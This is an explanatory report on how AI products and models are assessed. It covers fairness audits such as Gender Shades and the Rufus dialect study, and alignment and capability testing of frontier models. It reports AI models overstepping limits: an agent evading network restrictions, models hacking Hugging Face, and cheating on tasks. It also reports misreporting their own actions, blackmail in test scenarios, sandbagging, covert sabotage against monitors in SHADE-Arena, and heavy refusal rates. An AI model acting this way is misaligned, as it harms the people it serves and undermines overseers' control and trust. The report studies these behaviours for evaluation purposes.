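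Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had by then paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

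In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level but still released it, with restricted cyber functions. In November, it gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So a Critical rating determines who gets a model and under what safeguards, but doesn't keep it off the market.

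The five tests also exclude many harms. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, choosing to handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Help Net Security still listed persuasion as part of the framework in August 2026. Because of the change, a safety researcher who finds that a model is alarmingly persuasive has no Preparedness threshold to cite. Someone who finds that the bank's chatbot gives immigrants worse advice would have none either, because that harm is neither sudden nor new.

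A company can also rewrite its own rules. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, and said it was making its safeguards stricter. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had already dropped an earlier pledge to pause, which the company's safety staff can no longer cite.

Some frameworks are vague about who makes decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's description of its governance structure at 25%. The developer divided its process into planning, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding, and said that "senior decision-makers" took part, but gave too little detail about which bodies they sat on.

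### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and it misreported its own actions. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, though the reports don't identify them.

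Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions.

In this case, an alignment assessment stopped a release. But the three tracked categories in the 2025 framework don't cover a model exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work. OpenAI may have had an internal standard for both, especially since it was rewriting the framework at the time. The press accounts don't include any passing score, who made the decision, or whether anyone argued against it.

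The decision was probably also easier than it looks. An assistant that lies about what it has done is a bad product, whatever one thinks about AI safety. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and after the Hugging Face incident it could expect close scrutiny of its next release. Ethics teams get results with much the same arguments, by pointing to product quality and a recent crisis. If the safety staff had stopped a model that customers would have been happy with, that would be stronger evidence of their power.

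In November, OpenAI named the model as an example of holding one back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more like a delay than the cancellation some headlines described.

OpenAI also halted training that September because of a different model. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, though someone still has to give that order.

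### When companies break up the teams

Since 2023, several companies have closed or dispersed AI ethics or alignment teams. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept a central office that sets its responsible AI rules. Meta split up its responsible AI team that November and moved most members to generative AI work. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and spread the remaining members across its other research groups.

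The companies argue for dispersal on the grounds that specialists do more good when they work closer to the products. The interviews give this some support. Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams within product or engineering organisations that could set better priorities when they knew more about the product teams' plans. But working nearby didn't guarantee that knowledge, and a product manager in one such organisation said that colleagues sometimes kept release dates secret. The argument fits Microsoft less well, because the team it cut had worked with product designers and the office it kept was farther from the products.

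Moving people around also causes problems. Ethics staff depend heavily on personal relationships, and Ali and colleagues found that reorganisations kept breaking these relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. When ethics staff are dispersed across teams, a specialist may report to the manager whose launch she wants to delay. Some team closures leave the work undone or leave it to volunteers. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that after their company laid off a senior ethics employee, they had informally taken on part of the job, unpaid.

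The closures are hard to reconcile with the growing professionalism that Deng and colleagues describe, but a company can close a central team while its remaining staff follow better procedures than before. Researchers may also now find most of their interviewees at companies that kept their specialists, which would make the industry look healthier than it is.

### Whether the authority comes from the job or the rule

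OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on alignment grounds two years after dissolving its best-known alignment team. This suggests that a finding's influence doesn't depend on having a separate team, but one case isn't enough to show that such teams are unnecessary, particularly as the company still employed many people who did alignment work.

Ethics staff had more bargaining power at companies that required a release review than at companies that didn't. But as the case of the applied scientist with three months until launch shows, a procedure can have little effect when leaders have already set the date. Safety researchers have a strong bargaining position on cyberattacks and a much weaker one on persuasion. These differences seem to come more from rules, and from leaders' willingness to apply them, than from anything special about either job.

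A written threshold can shift the burden of proof, so that uncertainty favours caution rather than launch. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had worked at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company carried on as before. By contrast, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because its staff could not show that the model was below the Critical level.

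For ethics teams, the nearest equivalent is a legal requirement, which the company can't repeal. This is why they are so keen to involve a lawyer. But a company could also set its own thresholds for ordinary harms. The bank might decide, before anyone builds the chatbot, not to launch in any language where the error rate on fees is more than twice the rate in English. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a determined executive could waive it, but the executive would have to overrule the bank's own policy, probably in writing, which is more awkward than ignoring a reviewer's advice.

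## How ethics practitioners assess a product

The bank's limit on fee errors would work only if someone measured the errors. That person would need to decide what counts as an error, which customers to compare and how many questions to ask. Any of these choices could change whether the chatbot passes.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, wrote out a procedure that a company's own staff can follow before a launch. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed heavily from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors expect a paper trail. The procedure has five stages:

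| Stage | What the assessors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Settle what the product is for and whom it may affect | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Gather existing records and chase missing ones | Checklist; descriptions of the data and the model |
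| Testing | Try to make the likeliest and worst failures happen | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on changes | Plan for fixes; audit report |

The assessors write most of these documents, the product team supplies the records of its data and model, and the two write the plan for fixes together. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The paper doesn't report a trial on a real product, so it is better evidence of what a careful assessment would include than of which problems it would find.

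### What the product is for and whom it may harm

Suppose the bank also buys a tool that reads applications for call-centre jobs and picks the people to interview. An assessor would first establish what the tool will be used for and in what setting. The same software could suggest a reading order to a recruiter who looks at every application, or it could reject people without anyone reading their applications, and the second use needs a much tougher assessment. Regulators already take this approach with medical devices, where the intended use determines how much checking a device needs.

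A tool for detecting child abuse may leave a child in danger if it misses a case, and a false alarm may separate a family. Raji and colleagues think a company developing such a tool might have to stall or cancel the project, whatever the error rates. At a 2024 workshop reported by Freedom to Tinker, Raji also called for banning certain uses of AI because audits have limits.

Next, the assessor identifies the people affected. For the hiring tool, these include the applicants, the recruiters who have to defend its choices, and people who don't apply because they have heard that a machine reads the forms. Raji and colleagues want outside experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in this review, since developers often can't see their own assumptions. The photo booth could harm people too, because it may never take a picture of some autistic people or of people who grew up with different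 norms about smiling.

The assessor then writes an impact assessment, a structured account of who a product may harm, how, and what the company will do about it. In Raji and colleagues' version, she lists the social, economic and cultural effects and judges how severe each would be in this particular setting. A few lines of the bank's might look like this:

| Who | Possible harm | How to check | Possible response |
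|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from one ethnic group | The tool rejects them more often | Compare selection rates between groups | Change the criteria or the cut-off |
| Suitable applicants from any group | The tool rejects them by mistake | Have recruiters read a random sample of rejected forms | Send borderline cases to a person |
| People who took time off to care for someone | The tool reads the gap as unreliability | Submit pairs of forms that differ only in the gap | Remove the criterion |
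| Anyone the tool rejects | Nobody can explain or correct the decision | Ask rejected applicants to try to appeal | Name a person who can reverse it |

To decide what to test first, the assessors use a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. They go through the ways the product could fail and rate each risk high, medium or low by its likelihood and severity.

### Choosing something to count

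Each line of the impact assessment needs a measure, and an assessor can easily pick one just because it's available. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners altered their systems to fit the metrics in a fairness toolkit, even when the metrics didn't suit those systems.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) identifies a problem in tests of language models for dialect bias. Hofmann and colleagues had given models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked them to guess the writer's job or choose a criminal sentence. The models linked the African American English tweets with less prestigious jobs and more crime. But the crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions had also tidied the tweets. Harvey and colleagues searched the dataset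 for common swear words and found more of them in the original than in the standard version over 10% of the time, so the models may have reacted partly to the swearing.

Those tests also asked models for things that no customer would ask of a shopping or banking chatbot. Harvey and colleagues argue that assessors should measure quality-of-service harm, meaning that the product does its job worse for some people than for others. How to judge whether it does its job depends on the product. A shopping assistant that won't answer a direct question has failed, but a tutoring chatbot may be right to refuse if its makers don't want it to give away the answer. The assessor could count the bank chatbot's wrong answers about fees. She could start assessing the hiring tool by measuring the share of each group that gets an interview.

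### The hiring tool's selection rates

Suppose a disaggregated test shows that the tool selects 60 of 200 applicants (30%) from one group and 42 of 200 (21%) from another. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

Four US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that if this ratio is below four-fifths, they will generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The hiring tool's ratio is below that threshold. *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), covers how existing law on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI. New York City's bias-audit law also relies on impact ratios.

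The assessor should also ask whether the gap could be luck. The usual check is a two-proportion test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if the tool treated both groups alike. Overall, the tool selected 102 of 400 people, or 25.5%, so

$$z=\frac{0.30-0.21}{\sqrt{0.255\times0.745\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}}\approx 2.06.$$

A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time, just under the conventional limit of 5%. So the ratio and the test agree here, but they often don't:

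| Selected, first group | Selected, second group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 42 of 200 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| 12 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 4.70 |

In the second row, the ratio is lower than in the first, but chance alone would produce such a gap about 30% of the time. If the tool had picked two more people from the second group, the ratio would have been 0.83 and it would have passed. In the third row, the tool easily passes the four-fifths rule, although the gap is almost certainly not due to chance and the second group has lost 300 interviews because of it.

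The regulations allow agencies to disregard a large gap based on small numbers, and to act on a small gap if it is both statistically and practically significant. This leaves plenty of room for argument, and US courts have used both the ratio and significance tests, which often give opposite results.

An assessor would do better to report a range than a pass or fail. For the 400 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. The true ratio could therefore be well above four-fifths, even though the tool failed both checks. For the 80 applicants, the interval runs from about 0.31 to 1.45, which rules out very little.

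### Equal selection or equal errors

The bank might object that the tool is simply picking the best applicants, but that appeals to a different standard of fairness. Under *equal selection rates*, the tool selects the same share of each group. Under *equal error rates*, it wrongly rejects the same share of suitable people in each group and wrongly selects the same share of unsuitable ones.

Both standards sound reasonable, but a tool generally can't meet both if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants. Suppose that 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second would do the job well:

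| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people the tool selected | 42 of 50 (84%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Unsuitable people the tool selected | 18 of 150 (12%) | 21 of 175 (12%) |
| All the people it selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are unchanged and still unequal. To raise the second group's rate to 30%, the tool would have to select 18 more people from it. Only four suitable people remain, so at least 14 of the 18 would be unsuitable. The tool would then select at least 35 of the 175 unsuitable people in the second group, or 20%, compared with 12% in the first.

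The same thing happens with other numbers. Call the base rate *b*, the share of suitable people selected *t*, and the share of unsuitable people selected *f*. A group's selection rate is

$$s = tb + f(1-b) = f+(t-f)b.$$

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by

$$s_1-s_2=(t-f)(b_1-b_2).$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*. In the second case, the tool is as likely to select an unsuitable person as a suitable one, so the bank would do just as well choosing people at random.

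The bank can't decide which standard to choose from the algebra alone. Equal error rates would give every suitable applicant the same chance, whichever group they belong to. But nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed, so the bank would have to estimate *t* and *f* from something else, probably its managers' ratings of past employees. If the managers were biased, the base rates would be wrong, and the tool could look fair because it repeats the managers' mistakes. Selection rates are much easier to check because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of merit. But the bank could equalise them by picking people at random from the second group, which would do little to help that group.

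Raji and colleagues regard this sort of choice as a question of values, which the organisation should answer by stating what it cares about. They suggest that the field could develop tolerable limits like those in safety engineering, but they don't propose any.

### Users, fixes and a second test

After counting outcomes, the assessor also needs to see how people use the tool. Recruiters may have promised to review every rejection and then stopped after a week. Or they may have learned to distrust the tool and ignore it, in which case its selection rates matter less than the recruiters' own. A few afternoons with the recruiters would probably show whether either has happened. Interviews with rejected applicants could show whether anyone understood the decision or managed to challenge it.

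It is easy to leave users out of an assessment. Raji and colleagues warn that users often understand a product differently from its designers, but the fieldwork in their procedure consists mainly of interviews with the people who build the system. Companies also find it hard to involve users, according to research that Ahlawat and colleagues cite.

The assessor and the engineers then agree on changes to the model or to other parts of the product. For the photo booth, Raji and colleagues suggest more varied training data, an on-screen request for permission, and turning the smile trigger off by default. At the bank, the tool might be rewarding an unbroken work history, which may have little to do with answering phones. Removing that criterion could narrow the gap without lowering the standard for anyone.

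The bank should then repeat the test with enough applicants to detect any remaining gap. If the true rates were still 30% and 21%, a test with 200 people from each group would find a significant gap only a little over half the time, so the bank could easily change nothing important, get a non-significant result and conclude that it had solved the problem. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, it would need about 370 applicants from each group.

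### *Gender Shades* and what the companies changed

The best-known disaggregated test of commercial AI products predates chatbots. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services, sold to software developers, came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese provider Face++.

Two existing photo collections were unsuitable because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin-type labels on a six-point medical scale. The researchers classified people by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different.

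They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table shows the percentage of faces that each service misclassified, and in the last column the gap between its best and worst groups when researchers repeated the test in August 2018:

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Gap in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
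| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 16.7 |

(Buolamwini and Gebru label these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, the share of "female" or "male" answers that are correct. But in a group made up only of women, every answer of "female" is correct, so the figures must be the share of each group that the software got wrong.)

A developer who saw only Microsoft's overall accuracy of 93.7% would not have known that the service misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Testing by only gender or only skin type would have shown only part of the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the photographs but at least 61% of each service's errors.

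Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could explain the pattern, since the African parliaments' pictures tended to be of lower quality. They looked at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that subset and nobody else. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, though skin colour itself may not be the cause either. The training data may have included too few faces like these, or too few women with short hair.

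Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall errors fell too, so the companies didn't have to make the services worse for anyone else. IBM and Microsoft cited the original study when they announced their updates, and implied that they had used more varied training data.

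Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study hadn't named. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that public naming pushed the three named companies to act, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Buolamwini had also led the original audit, which gave her an interest in finding that it worked. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study themselves, so it is hard to believe that it had no effect.

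IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 16.97%. IBM had run its own version of the test and counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A developer whose product needs an answer for every photograph would get the higher error rate.

### An audit of Amazon's shopping chatbot

Harvey and colleagues applied their approach to Rufus, a chatbot in Amazon's US app that answers questions about products. Because Amazon built Rufus on its own language model, earlier tests of GPT-4 and similar models provided little information about it.

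Harvey and colleagues took 30 questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said shoppers were asking. They used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions from standard American English into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, using grammatical patterns catalogued by linguists. They also made each version progressively sloppier by removing the capital letters, then removing the punctuation, and then adding typos. This produced 24 versions of each question, or 720 prompts in total.

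They entered the prompts by hand in the Amazon app, using a new account and clearing the chat history after each prompt. Repeated prompts produced the same answers, so they asked each only once. They marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information. They marked it as incorrect if it was factually wrong or failed to point to the relevant text on the product page.

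Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard English (p < .01). It also gave significantly more unsure answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English. Typos made the differences larger.

The absence of the verb "to be" explained many of the failures. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). Without the verb, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69%). The 144 prompts are probably variants of only six questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large. Unlike a fairness score, this finding also gives Amazon's engineers a specific problem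 to fix.

The results for the other two dialects are less informative. Multi-VALUE had few Chicano English features to apply, so it left many of those prompts identical to the originals, and Rufus could hardly treat them differently. Some of the Appalachian prompts had so many dialect features that Harvey and colleagues thought they no longer meant the same thing as the originals, and had to generate them again.

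Real shoppers may also write differently from the text Multi-VALUE produces. Native speakers had checked samples of its output for every dialect except Singaporean English, which had some of the worst results. Harvey and colleagues therefore claim only to have found bias against text in certain dialects, not bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans. They would have preferred to recruit speakers of each dialect, but that takes time and money that outside auditors often lack.

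As a cheaper method, they also built a copy of Rufus from another company's model, GPT-4o-mini, and instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy could answer 1,620 prompts automatically, and it matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. That match is less impressive if both rarely expressed uncertainty, because they would then agree on almost every prompt anyway. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it couldn't be used to check whether answers were right.

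### Where the method breaks down

Disaggregated testing requires the assessor to know who belongs to which group. Buolamwini and Gebru could label photographs, and Harvey and colleagues could write their own prompts, but the bank probably doesn't record its applicants' ethnicity or its customers' first language. It could ask people, though some will refuse, or guess from their names. Guessing tends to hide the problem. Suppose the bank guesses wrong for a random fifth of each group of 200 applicants. The group it labels as the first would really contain 160 people from the first and 40 from the second, and the other label would have the reverse mix. The selection rates would appear to be

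$$0.8\times30\%+0.2\times21\%=28.2\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\times21\%+0.2\times30\%=22.8\%,$$

and the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81. The tool would now pass the four-fifths rule, purely because of the bank's mistakes. Collecting better data can do harm too. To make face analysis fairer, IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had had no chance to agree.

Some harms have no agreed measure. An assessor can count wrong answers about fees, but not the humiliation of explaining a debt to a machine. Researchers are still working out how to measure whether a chatbot flatters people or encourages them to depend on it. The bank could count complaints instead, but the customers with the worst experience may be the least likely to complain. It would be better to report what customers said in interviews and admit that there is no score.

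Products also change after an audit. IBM's 2017 figures were out of date before most people had heard of *Gender Shades*, and Rufus was still in beta when Harvey and colleagues tested it. Repeating the same test helps, but a company may learn to pass it without improving in general. Raji and Buolamwini had some protection from this because nobody had given the companies the original photographs, but the published description was detailed enough for IBM to build a similar set. An assessor who expects to test a product again should probably keep some of her questions secret.

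Finally, a result may not hold in another setting. The companies in *Gender Shades* improved at guessing gender, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later found large disparities on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It tested 189 face recognition programs and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. The hiring tool's impact ratio also describes only one set of applicants for one job. If the bank advertised in different places next year, it might attract different applicants, and the ratio could change even with the same software.

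## How alignment researchers assess a model

The company that developed the bank's model sells it to thousands of businesses, some of which will use it for things nobody has thought of yet, so the company can't sample its users the way the bank can sample its job applicants. Its alignment researchers therefore start by asking how someone could do serious damage with the model, or how the model could do damage unprompted. They then build a situation in which they could watch it happen.

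Alignment researchers use two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when researchers push it to do its best, such as whether it can break into a company's network. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks into a network that its instructions put off limits. A model's tendencies and safeguards matter a great deal once it can hack, whereas a model that can't hack is no threat to networks whatever its tendencies.

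### From a threat to a task

OpenAI's definition of its Critical level of cyber capability specifies a hardened target and a model that gets "only a high level desired goal". These details are specific enough to build a test from, unlike a phrase such as "dangerous at hacking".

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that simulates the network of a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave no further instructions.

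Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 of its attempts, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished but took nearly three times as long, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks two years earlier, when the American and British institutes first tested a model together before its release.

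The range still differed from real companies' networks. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which the range left out. But the range had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, which probably make many real networks easier to attack. The National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

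AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That is a separate threat and would need its own test, probably one that compares people who have the model with people who don't.

### Drawing out the best performance

A low score is only reassuring if the model had a fair chance to do well. Researchers call getting the model's best performance "elicitation". They give the model suitable tools and enough time and computing power, and remove whatever might make it refuse. For its cyber tests, AISI has given models access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. OpenAI says the purpose of switching them off is to measure "underlying capability".

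AISI has found that raising the usual cap on the computing power a model can use in tests changes which tasks it can solve and how fast AI as a whole appears to be improving. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it.

A capability score is a minimum, because someone else might elicit better performance from the model. Establishing that minimum takes few runs. A single success on Zero Energy would have shown that GPT-6.2 Astra could do it. Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs puts its success rate under those conditions at 78% or more with 95% confidence, since 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05.

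To show that a model falls *below* a threshold, a developer must establish the most it can do, which is much harder. One approach is to count every refusal as a success, so a model that answers 60 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15 scores 75 out of 100. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a description of this approach from OpenAI's system card for the model, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The approach doesn't account for wrong answers that might have been right with better elicitation. It can also make a model that has only become more cautious look more capable, and the commentary offers this as a likely explanation for the few large jumps in Astra's scores.

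### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

The evaluator METR is best known for measuring "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. To measure it, METR needs people to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and estimates that this could easily cost over a million dollars.

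That works out to more than $300 an hour, which seems high, and an evaluator might find cheaper experts. But somebody would still have to invent the tasks, and the evaluator would then have to arrange a hundred stints of about four working days each. By the time they finished, the next model might do all of the tasks easily, as happened with Zero Energy, and the test couldn't show what that model is unable to do.

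METR has also had trouble measuring how much AI tools speed up software developers. One difficulty, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. With agents, she starts all three together and finishes them in three hours. A study that timed single tasks would find that AI had slowed her down, because each task took three hours instead of two, even though she did six hours' work in three. METR is changing the design of these studies and looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of the agents' transcripts.

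AISI defines cheating as doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden in order to complete a task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%. It isn't obvious how to score these attempts. Counting a cheat as a success overstates the model's skill at the intended task, but counting it as a failure may understate the danger, because a criminal wouldn't care how the model got the result. Cheating is also evidence of the model's tendencies, which the test wasn't designed to measure.

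### Testing what a model tends to do

In a propensity evaluation, researchers give a model an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does. For the bank's chatbot, they might simulate a customer who reports a lost card and then says they have found it, to see whether the model cancels the card anyway. Researchers have to word the model's instructions carefully. If the instructions practically invite misbehaviour, researchers learn little about the model's own tendencies. If the instructions emphatically forbid it, the test may miss a failure that would occur under ordinary instructions.

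In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, examined OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the models were already on the market, but both companies tested them through their developer interfaces, with some external filters relaxed. The results therefore don't describe what a user of ChatGPT or the Claude app would have seen.

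Bowman and colleagues had one Claude model play the user and invent the setting, while another scored the conversations. They ran about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. This method tests many situations with little effort, but the scores depended heavily on 250 starting instructions that the researchers call "fairly arbitrary", and they warn that only clear differences between models are meaningful.

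Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". In most tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and praise them. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 worked for a wealth-management firm that wanted more revenue. It proposed moving a 68-year-old widow, who had said she was worried about volatility, into risky investments that would roughly triple the firm's fees from her. An ethics practitioner at the firm would have been looking for proposals like this one, which the researchers classified as cooperation with misuse.

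OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a business's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than its own o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. On questions that can lead a model to make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up facts more often. The bank might not want either kind of model, since customers would abandon a chatbot that refuses most questions, and a confident mistake about a fee costs someone money.

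Each company's tests were probably hardest on its own models. OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed while looking for weaknesses in OpenAI models, and acknowledged that Claude's good results were expected for this reason. Anthropic had built blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. However, the technical setup of Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the researchers used a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6% of transcripts.

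For these reasons, the exercise is a poor guide to which company's models were safer, but better evidence that certain behaviours exist. After some changes to the blackmail scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues recommend reading such results as proof that a model will do this in some circumstances, not as a measure of how often to expect it.

They also used SHADE-Arena to test a capability for a related harm. In this test, researchers tell a model to carry out a harmful side task during an ordinary job without a monitoring model detecting it. Because the model is following instructions, the test measures how well it could hide sabotage but not whether it would choose to. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mostly because they handled the tools better.

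### What a clean result proves

Suppose researchers run the lost-card scenario 300 times and the model never cancels a card by mistake. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*) to the power of 300. The conventional 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

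So the true rate could be as high as about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.) If the model handles a million comparable conversations a day across all the businesses that use it, a 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 wrongly cancelled cards a day. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million sessions |
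|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168, so the three million runs in the last row would cost about $500 million at that rate. A short chat about a bank card costs far less, but a person, or more likely another model, would still have to check three million transcripts.

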